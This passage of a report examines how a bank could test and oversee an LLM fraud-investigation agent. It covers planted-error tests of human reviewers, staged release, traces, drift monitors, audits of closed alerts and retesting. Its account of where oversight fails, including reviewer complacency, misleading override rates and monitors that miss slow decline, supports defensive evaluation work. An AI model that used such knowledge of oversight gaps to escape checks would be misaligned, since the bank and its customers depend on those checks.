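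An AI's recommendation can also change how much evidence people require without changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as those who worked alone.

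Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but their participants were lay people, and expertise meant knowledge relevant to word puzzles. The result is a good reason to measure investigators' standards of evidence, but it doesn't predict how far an agent would shift them.

### Whether experts resist automation bias

Experts may be less prone to automation bias on tasks from their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Other studies of experts on realistic tasks did find automation bias, but the evidence was much weaker than in studies of online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The studies also differed in other ways, including task difficulty,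 so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) provides some support, finding that analysts who look for links between crimes often checked the AI's suggestions against their traditional methods. Fraud investigators have similar habits and a personal stake in being right, but they may also have hundreds of alerts waiting. The Greek teachers were also experts, yet they let some obviously unfair marks stand.

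Experts can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Information about the patient's background did improve it. The researchers conclude that it is usually better to give a case entirely to a person or entirely to the AI than to have a person decide with the AI's help.

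A field experiment in lending had more encouraging results. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had people evaluate loan applications with an algorithm, varying how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gain came from a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections, and that too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons didn't greatly increase disagreement, but it helped evaluators notice when those reasons contradicted each other. The corrections reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals.

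This experiment is the closest of the non-fraud ones to a bank investigator's work. But a bank's fraud reviewers have less chance to find out when they were right to disagree, because a bank may never learn that a closed alert was fraud, whereas a lender eventually learns whether an approved borrower repays.

Reviewers probably add the most when they have information the agent lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found, in data from a small-business lender, that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used "soft information", such as impressions from personal contact. An investigator who can call the customer has a similar advantage over one who only rereads the agent's file.

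### A planted-error test

The direct way to measure review is to plant known errors in case files and count how many the investigators catch:

1. Choose past alerts with established answers and have the agent write a case file for each.
2. Alter some of the files so that the evidence appears to support the wrong decision. Use several types of error, such as an invented phone call, a wrong total, missing transactions, an omitted message and a bad conclusion from true facts.
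3. Leave most files sound, so that reviewers don't expect an error in each one.
4. Give each alert to two investigators, one with only the records and the other with the records and the agent's file. Assign the versions at random and mix them throughout the day, so that practice and tiredness affect both equally.
5. Log each decision, the records the investigator opened and the time taken. Ask how demanding the work was.

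The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject. The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject.

Suppose the bank tests 500 alerts, and the agent's file recommends closing every one of them. In 50 cases the alert is a fraud and the file contains a planted error. The other 450 alerts are harmless, and their files are sound. These are invented results:

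| | Records only | Records and the agent's file |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds escalated, of 50 | 38 (76%) | 27 (54%) |
| Harmless alerts escalated, of 450 | 63 (14%) | 18 (4%) |
| Correct decisions, of 500 | 425 (85%) | 459 (92%) |
| Average time per alert | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |

With the agent's file, investigators miss 23 of the 50 frauds instead of 12, so their detection rate is 54%. Their false override rate is 4%. A bank that looked only at accuracy and speed would conclude that the file helps, because investigators make more correct decisions and work more than twice as fast with it.

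The measures that Benk and Miller used can show what changed. If H is the share of frauds escalated and F is the share of harmless alerts escalated,

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that investigators separate fraud from harmless alerts better, and a higher c means that they want more evidence before they escalate. In this example, d′ is about 1.8 with the records alone and 1.9 with the file, but c rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The file has hardly affected the investigators' ability to recognize fraud, but it has made them much more reluctant to escalate.

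The bank should also break the results down by type of error. Suppose the bank plants ten errors of each type, and the investigators with the file catch nine of the invented phone calls but only three of the cases with missing transactions. The bank might then add a completeness check on the tool instead of telling investigators to read more carefully.

With 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 40% to 67%. The bank should group the results by investigator, as with related cases, because one careless investigator can affect many results.

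### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Banks can easily count how often reviewers reject the agent's recommendations, but this override rate doesn't show whether they catch its errors. In this invented comparison, neither group of reviewers rejects any correct recommendations:

| | Good agent, attentive reviewers | Poor agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 files | 10 | 90 |
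| Share that reviewers reject | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 9 | 9 |
| Errors that remain | 1 | 81 |

Both banks have an override rate of 0.9%, but one is left with 81 times as many errors.

False overrides make the override rate even less informative. Suppose investigators reviewed all 7,850 of the month's closures, ten of which were frauds, and wrongly rejected 4% of the correct ones. The override rate would be about 4.0% if they caught none of the frauds and 4.1% if they caught all ten.

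A better agent can also make reviewers less careful. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) presents a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves, so a person and a very good system together can perform worse than a person and a weaker one. The bank should therefore repeat the planted-error test after it upgrades the agent, even if the new version makes fewer errors.

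Records of edits have the same weakness. The drafting system built by Naik and colleagues captures investigators' changes to its narratives and uses them to improve. These changes show which problems investigators noticed, but not whether an unchanged sentence was correct or simply unchecked.

### Changing how people review

**Deciding before seeing the recommendation.** Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately after first forming their own view. But working without a recommendation takes longer. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without one took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while those who received only a recommendation took 28.9. If the bank's investigators worked from the records alone, they would spend 14 minutes per alert instead of 6, or about 930 hours instead of 400 on the 4,000 alerts they receive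 each month. The bank could limit this approach to high-value alerts and a random sample of the rest.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues distinguish people who abandon a right answer for wrong advice from those who correct a wrong answer with good advice. The bank can count both if investigators record a provisional decision before they open the agent's file. Investigators should still be free to change that decision afterwards.

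**Showing records before conclusions.** A case file could open with the payments, messages and call log, and show the agent's narrative only after the investigator has looked at them. This should make missing evidence easier to notice, but none of these experiments tested this order by itself. The radiologist results offer some indirect support, since background information helped the radiologists and predictions didn't. The interface should also let investigators run their own searches, because the file may contain only records the agent chose.

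The evidence for giving reviewers reasons on both sides is mixed. In Benk and Miller's study, people given a recommendation and a way to explore other interpretations still required less evidence than people who worked alone. In the loan experiment, seeing the algorithm's reasons did help people choose when to disagree. An experiment by Matschak and colleagues, in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, may explain part of the difference. The explanations directly made people less likely to adopt wrong advice, but they also increased trust in the AI and made people see it as more responsible for the result, which had the opposite effect.

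A list of reasons for and against closure is therefore worth testing, preferably without a recommendation beside it.

**Limiting caseload.** Investigators with six minutes per alert can't do the checks that take fourteen, even if policy requires them. The right limit is harder to determine. After accounting for other factors, Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on their task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers hadn't assigned different workloads, so more careful people may have worked more slowly. A bank could run the planted-error test at two or three caseloads to see where detection begins to fall.

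**Giving reviewers authority to disagree.** Lu recommends clear rules about who makes the final decision and when a person may override the algorithm, and regular reviews of how overrides affect both kinds of error. This seems sensible, although the loan experiment didn't compare offices with and without such rules. The bank also has to make disagreement practical. Formal authority won't help much if managers judge investigators by the number of alerts they clear. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group identify errors and another correct them, so that rejecting a suggestion doesn't create extra work for whoever rejects it.

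If the bank can make only one change, it should probably have investigators decide first on a limited set of alerts. This change has better evidence than the others, and the bank can stop if its own planted-error test shows no benefit.

### Planting errors in live work

Investigators who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual, so a separate test could overstate how much they catch. Beck and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, placing deliberately altered items throughout a task to see whether people notice them. They didn't test whether this keeps reviewers alert.

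If a tester plants a false statement in a real customer's open case, a bank investigator might freeze the account or name the customer in a report to the authorities. The bank should therefore test with fictional customers or disguised copies of old cases, and software should block any real action on these test cases. The bank should also keep the test files out of its official records and out of any store of past cases that the agent uses.

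The test files have to look ordinary, or investigators will learn to recognize them. An account with only a few days of history, for example, would be easy to identify as fake. The files also take time away from real alerts. If 80 of the 4,000 files reviewed each month (2%) were tests, investigators would spend about eight hours a month on them, at six minutes each. The bank should pause the test when urgent alerts are waiting.

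Investigators should know that the bank plants errors, but not which files contain them. Using the results to improve the agent, the interface and the caseload is fairer than punishing individuals, especially when each person has seen only a few planted errors. Fear of punishment could also lead investigators to escalate everything, which would raise the detection rate and leave more innocent customers waiting.

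A bank that doesn't want to deceive its staff can have a second investigator independently decide a random sample of live alerts, with a third person settling disagreements, as it does when labeling test cases. This takes more work per error found because real errors are rare, and it misses frauds that both investigators overlook. But it puts no false statements in the queue, and it can reveal types of error that nobody thought to plant.

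## Releasing, monitoring and retesting the agent

An agent that passes every test can still fail on live data that the tests didn't include. A bank can limit the damage by expanding the agent's use in stages. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the usual sequence for AI software, in which a shadow deployment first logs a new version's outputs on live work without using them, and a canary release then gives that version a small share of the work.

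### Four stages of release

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: the agent works through past alerts with frozen records | Missed fraud, unsupported statements and costs on cases with known answers | Faults in live data, and fraud newer than the cases | The agent breaches any limit in its profile |
| Shadow run: the agent decides today's alerts, but nothing follows from its decisions | Missing fields, slow tools, and disagreements with investigators | How reviewers, customers and fraudsters will respond | An attempted prohibited action, an invented fact that could change a decision, or clearly worse results than in the replay |
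| Small live share: the agent handles 5% of alerts, and an investigator reviews every decision before it takes effect | Whether reviewers catch its errors, and whether handoffs work | Rare errors, and results without full review | Reviewers miss too many planted errors, or an alert disappears in a handoff |
| Wider use: the share grows in steps, and investigators review only escalations and samples | Complaints, appeals and changes in criminals' methods | Most missed fraud, unless the bank audits closed alerts | A breach of a monitoring limit, which sends the agent back a stage |

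The shadow run is the bank's best chance to measure the miss rate on live work. Investigators still handle all 10,000 alerts, so the bank gets a result for each one the agent would have closed. Once the agent closes alerts for real, the bank will no longer get most of those results. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes a shadow run of three to six months for its detector. A bank that waits 120 days for confirmations would need another four months after the run to get the last results.

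Simple faults can appear much sooner. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow run of a program that monitors an LLM agent's output for fabricated content. On the first day, the monitor raised a false alarm over star ratings that legitimately repeated across about ten sources. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. This is good evidence that the fix removed the false alarm, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real fault.

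A shadow run doesn't show how people will respond to the agent, because its decisions don't reach them. Investigators don't see the agent's case files, so they can't become less careful because of them, and customers can't complain about freezes that the agent only recommended. Fraudsters see only the effects of the investigators' decisions, so they can't discover a weakness that only the agent has. Once the agent starts closing alerts, payments that exploit the weakness go through, and fraudsters repeat the methods that succeeded.

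In the live share, the bank's agent would handle about 500 alerts a month, ten of them fraudulent. Even if the agent missed 20% of frauds, it would have an 11% chance of catching all ten, so this stage can't establish the miss rate. The stage can reveal broken processes while they affect few customers. The bank should pick the alerts at random and compare them with alerts that investigators handle in the same weeks. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the data can shift even during such a comparison, so good results in one fortnight may not continue into the next.

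The usual schedule for releasing software is too short for fraud detection. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new version 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) starts with 1–5%. Two days may be enough to notice crashes and annoyed users, but a bank won't have confirmed most of the missed fraud by then.

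*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for trials to have an explicit stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop them. At a bank, that person shouldn't be the manager whose budget depends on the agent's savings. The paper also treats any version that changes during the trial as a new candidate, so a team that adjusts the instructions halfway through has to restart the trial.

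### What a trace must contain

When a closed alert turns out to be fraud, the bank has to reconstruct what the agent knew and why the software let it close the case. For that, the trace needs:

- the exact model version, instructions, harness settings, tools, access rights and thresholds in force at the time
- the alert and its risk score
- every tool call, with its arguments, time and complete result
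- every automatic check and its outcome
- the agent's case file and decision, and what the software then did
- every human change, with the original text, the new text, the person, the time and the reason

Hsu and colleagues would also record the hosting environment and the accountable owner. A model's name may not be enough to identify it, because a vendor can update the model without changing the name.

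The trace must contain complete results because records and tools change. If the trace of the scam case contained only the query and the word "success", someone who reran the query after a repair would get all 160 rows and not know that the agent had received only 100. Testers can check for such gaps by giving a colleague the trace of a month-old case and asking what the agent saw. The trace is incomplete if the colleague has to ask the developers.

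Complete traces also contain sensitive customer data. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends redaction and access controls to prevent leaks from the logs. However, tight controls can slow an investigation. During an earlier decline in Claude's quality, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine, according to a company report quoted by Willison (2025). A bank should decide in advance who may open full traces during an incident, and log each time they do.

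### Early and late signals

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors and failed data checks | At once | Wrong data that passes the checks |
| Unsupported statements | The same day, if software and a judge check each file | Omitted evidence, and errors the judge doesn't recognize |
| Escalation rate | The same day | More false escalations that offset more missed fraud |
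| Cost, steps and tools used per alert | The same day | Wrong decisions that take the usual amount of work |
| Confirmed fraud | Days to months later | Fraud that nobody reports |
| Complaints and appeals | Weeks to months later | Customers who give up or don't know about the error |

The early signals can all look normal while the agent gets much worse. Suppose the bank's agent reviews 10,000 alerts, 200 of which are fraud. It closes 6,000 alerts, including 4 of the frauds, and escalates the rest. If criminals find a weakness and the miss rate rises from 2% to 10%, the agent closes only 16 more alerts, and the escalation rate falls from 40% to 39.84%.

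*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found a similar problem in a simulated mental-health classifier. Precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without true outcomes gave a reliable warning. A monitor that received outcomes without delay reacted soon after the decline began. With realistic delays of months to years, it never reacted during the simulation.

Changes in the agent's behavior are a more useful early sign of trouble than its escalation rate alone. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests monitoring the mix of tool calls and rerunning stress tests when that mix changes. If the agent used to read customers' messages in 60% of card cases and now reads them in 20%, the bank can investigate that day.

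Outcomes that arrive late need to be assigned to the version that made the decision. If the agent closes a case in October and the customer reports it as fraud in December, the error counts against the version that closed it. A chart by date of complaint would assign the error to the version running in December.

### Auditing closed alerts

Ten of the 7,850 alerts that the agent closed in the original invented month were frauds. If investigators check a random sample of 500, the chance that it contains none of the ten is

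C(7840, 500) / C(7850, 500) ≈ (1 − 500/7850)¹⁰ ≈ 52%

A clean audit is therefore weak evidence. At 95% confidence, it is consistent with as many as 45 frauds among the closed alerts. Since the agent escalated 190 frauds, its miss rate could be as high as 19%.

Larger samples help, at $20 per review:

| Closed alerts reviewed | Chance of finding no fraud | Frauds found on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
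| 500 | 52% | 0.6 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 1.3 | $20,000 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 2.5 | $40,000 |

The bank can also use more of the 500 reviews on alerts with high risk scores. Six of the ten missed frauds were among the 1,850 closed alerts with scores of 0.60 or higher. If investigators review 400 of those alerts and 100 of the other 6,000, the chance of finding none of the ten frauds falls from 52% to 22%.

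This design detects problems well but measures them poorly, because each fraud found among the low-scoring alerts would count as 60 frauds, even though that group contains only four.

Financial auditors face a similar problem when they check a company's transactions. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) sample large transactions more often and can use an AI's predictions to choose among them. Their confidence intervals remain valid whenever the auditor stops sampling. They also describe a method that uses the predictions to narrow the intervals and stops using them if they turn out to be useless. A bank could adapt these methods to estimate how much of the money in closed alerts was stolen.

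Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine audits with everyday review. A person reviews every decision with a confidence score below a threshold and spot-checks the rest at random, say one in 20. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises and people review more decisions. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. The share of errors that escape review then stays within

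(1/η + 1/γ) / n

of the bank's target, where γ is the chance of a spot check, η controls how far the threshold moves, and n is the expected number of errors so far.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor or fraud changes, but it is weak when errors are rare. If the bank spot-checks one case in 20, 1/γ is 20. At ten wrong closures a month, the bank takes 20 months to reach 200 errors, and even then the guarantee allows a gap of more than 10 percentage points. The method also assumes that reviewers are always right.

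### Checking a rate every day

If the bank runs an ordinary statistical test every day, each day brings another chance of a false alarm. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix repeatedly tested trial releases using tests that are valid only when run once. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied a standard test after every observation to data from LLM judges, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the series in which nothing had changed.

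A sequential test lets the bank check the agent constantly. Suppose the bank accepts minor unsupported statements in 0.5% of case files and would consider 2% a serious problem. Reviewers read randomly chosen files, and software keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 4 (0.02/0.005) for each file with an unsupported statement and by about 0.985 (0.98/0.995) for each file without one. The software raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

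If the true rate is 0.5% or lower, the score doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching the alarm level of 20, however often the bank checks it. Three bad files among the first 60 bring the score to about 27 and set off the alarm, while three among the first 100 leave it at about 15. If the rate is 2% from the start, the alarm goes off after somewhat under 300 reviews on average.

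When the agent performs well for a long time, the score falls toward zero, which delays the alarm if a problem later appears. The bank can reset the score to 1 each month and raise the alarm level to 240. The chance of any false alarm in a year is then at most 12/240, or 5%.

Each important type of alert needs its own score. In Li's tests, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors did. Running more monitors raises the chance of a false alarm, so each needs a higher alarm threshold.

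An alarm based on an LLM judge can also mean that the judge has changed. To check for this, Li has the current judge repeatedly regrade a fixed set of human-labeled items. The agent can't affect those grades, so a shift in them must come from the judge. This method detected a new version of the judge in all 60 test runs and correctly identified a stricter grading prompt as the cause in 110 of 120. A bank could do this cheaply with a few hundred labeled case files.

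### When to test again

Small changes can do damage that ordinary tests miss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding agent in March and April 2026. One reduced how much the model reasoned by default. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, leaving the agent without a record of why it was doing things. The third was an instruction to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

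The bug got through human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The word limit passed weeks of testing before one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of tests on every change to the agent's system instructions and to releasing riskier changes gradually.

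A bank could easily make a similar mistake. An instruction to keep case files under 100 words would save investigators' time, but the agent might leave out the evidence in the customer's favor. The right amount of retesting depends on the change:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All tests, including attacks and planted errors for reviewers, then a new shadow run |
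| New instructions | Old and new versions on the same full set of cases |
| New tool or data format | Fault injection for that tool, and all cases that depend on it |
| New permission | Tests of prohibited actions and attacks, then a live trial with approval of every action |
| New fraud pattern | Fresh cases of that type, then the thresholds and the overall miss rate |

The last change is easy to overlook, because nobody at the bank has touched the agent.

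### Structural tests

Running every case on the live model after each small edit is slow and expensive. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) from BMW and Amazon Web Services adapt a cheaper approach from ordinary software testing. They replace the model with a mock, which returns responses the tester has written, and use traces to see what the agent did. Assertions then check the trace automatically and fail the test if the expected action is missing.

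In one test, a customer gives BMW's driver-assistance agent a new phone number. The assertions check that the agent called the right tool with that number. They don't check the wording of the reply, so testers can run the same test in another language by translating the customer's message. In another test, a mock scripts the opening of a conversation, and the real model then takes over to book a tire change.

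A structural test for the capped transaction query could work like this:

1. A mock model requests 90 days of transactions.
2. A mock tool returns 100 of 160 rows and reports success.
3. The mock model asks to close the alert.
4. Assertions check that the harness compared the rows with the account balance, blocked the closure and put the alert in the investigators' queue.

This test takes seconds, uses no tokens and gives the same result every time. But it tests only the harness. The tester wrote the model's outputs, so the test can't show whether the live model would detect the missing rows. If a mock always opens the customer's messages, the test will still pass after an update that makes the real model stop opening them.

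Recorded tool results are similarly limited because they cover only the old agent's queries, and a new model may run a query that has no recorded answer. Testing the new model properly requires running it live against a frozen copy of the database.

Kohl and colleagues accept that structural tests can't detect missing or incorrectly built features. They recommend testing the components first, then their interactions, then the whole agent, and stopping at the first failure. Their evidence for the benefits is qualitative and comes from case studies at their own companies. They don't compare the results with those of teams without such tests.

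### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

When a stop condition triggers, the harness should block further closures, finish or cancel pending actions, and send open alerts to investigators with the evidence gathered so far. If a recent change caused the problem, the bank can return to the previous version, but this won't help against a new fraud pattern because the old version probably has the same weakness. For milder problems, the FSB's draft practices suggest closer monitoring or limiting the system to lower-risk work.

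Restoring the old version doesn't reopen the alerts that the faulty one closed. Suppose the transaction tool starts capping its results at 100 rows on May 3 and the bank notices on May 20. At 200 closures a day, the agent has closed about 3,400 alerts. If the traces record everything the tool returned, software can find the runs in which it returned exactly 100 rows. If there are 310, investigators need about 72 hours to recheck them at 14 minutes each, compared with nearly 800 hours for all 3,400. They should start with cases where the bank can still stop a payment or recover money.

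The bank should then turn the incident into a test. Kohl and colleagues recommend writing the test before the repair and confirming that the faulty version fails it. Otherwise, the bank might take a pass as proof that the repair worked when the test could never have failed. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* advises running such tests after every change in behavior and blocking the release if one fails. AWS is a vendor and gives no evidence of the effect of this advice, but following it takes little effort.

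As with attacks, developers may fix only the exact case they have seen. The bank could add versions with a cap of 250 rows, a different tool and a missing month in the middle, and withhold some of them from the developers. It should score these cases separately from ordinary work.

### Results from live use

The few published measurements from live systems usually come from the firms or developers that built them. In Australia, CommBank (2026) says an AI agent has contributed to three quarters of its card fraud rules. It also reports that fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, but it attributes only part of that fall to its fraud technology as a whole, so the agent's effect is unknown.

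*Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports on a money-mule detection system after one month of live use by three analysts. Monthly alerts rose from 211 under the old rules to 302, which the developers attribute to broader coverage. One month is too short to confirm many of those cases, and the LLM only wrote the explanations.

The most detailed results come from the Chinese online retailer JD.com, where an LLM system analyzes suspicious cases for human experts. *SHERLOCK* (2025) reports that the company randomly sent 80% of live cases to the new system and 20% to the old one, which explained its scores with standard templates. By JD.com's own measurements, average review time fell from 15.24 to 3.13 minutes, and experts accepted 82% of the analyses, up from 31%. The paper also reports that daily capacity rose from 945 to 4,600 cases. Both capacity figures match 240 staff hours divided by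 the average review time, so the researchers probably calculated them from the review times, and the rise isn't separate evidence.

The paper gives no miss rate for the live test. In a separate test on 1,000 cases, the main version caught 84% of malicious cases, up from 82% with the old system, but it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, up from 4%. The time saving is large and, because of the random assignment, probably real. It is unclear whether the experts' decisions improved.

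JD.com also uses the acceptance rate to monitor the system. If the seven-day average drops by 5%, the company retrains the model on the experts' corrections. After two rounds of retraining, acceptance reached 87%. But this rate is as ambiguous as an override rate, and any mistakes the experts fail to correct become training data.
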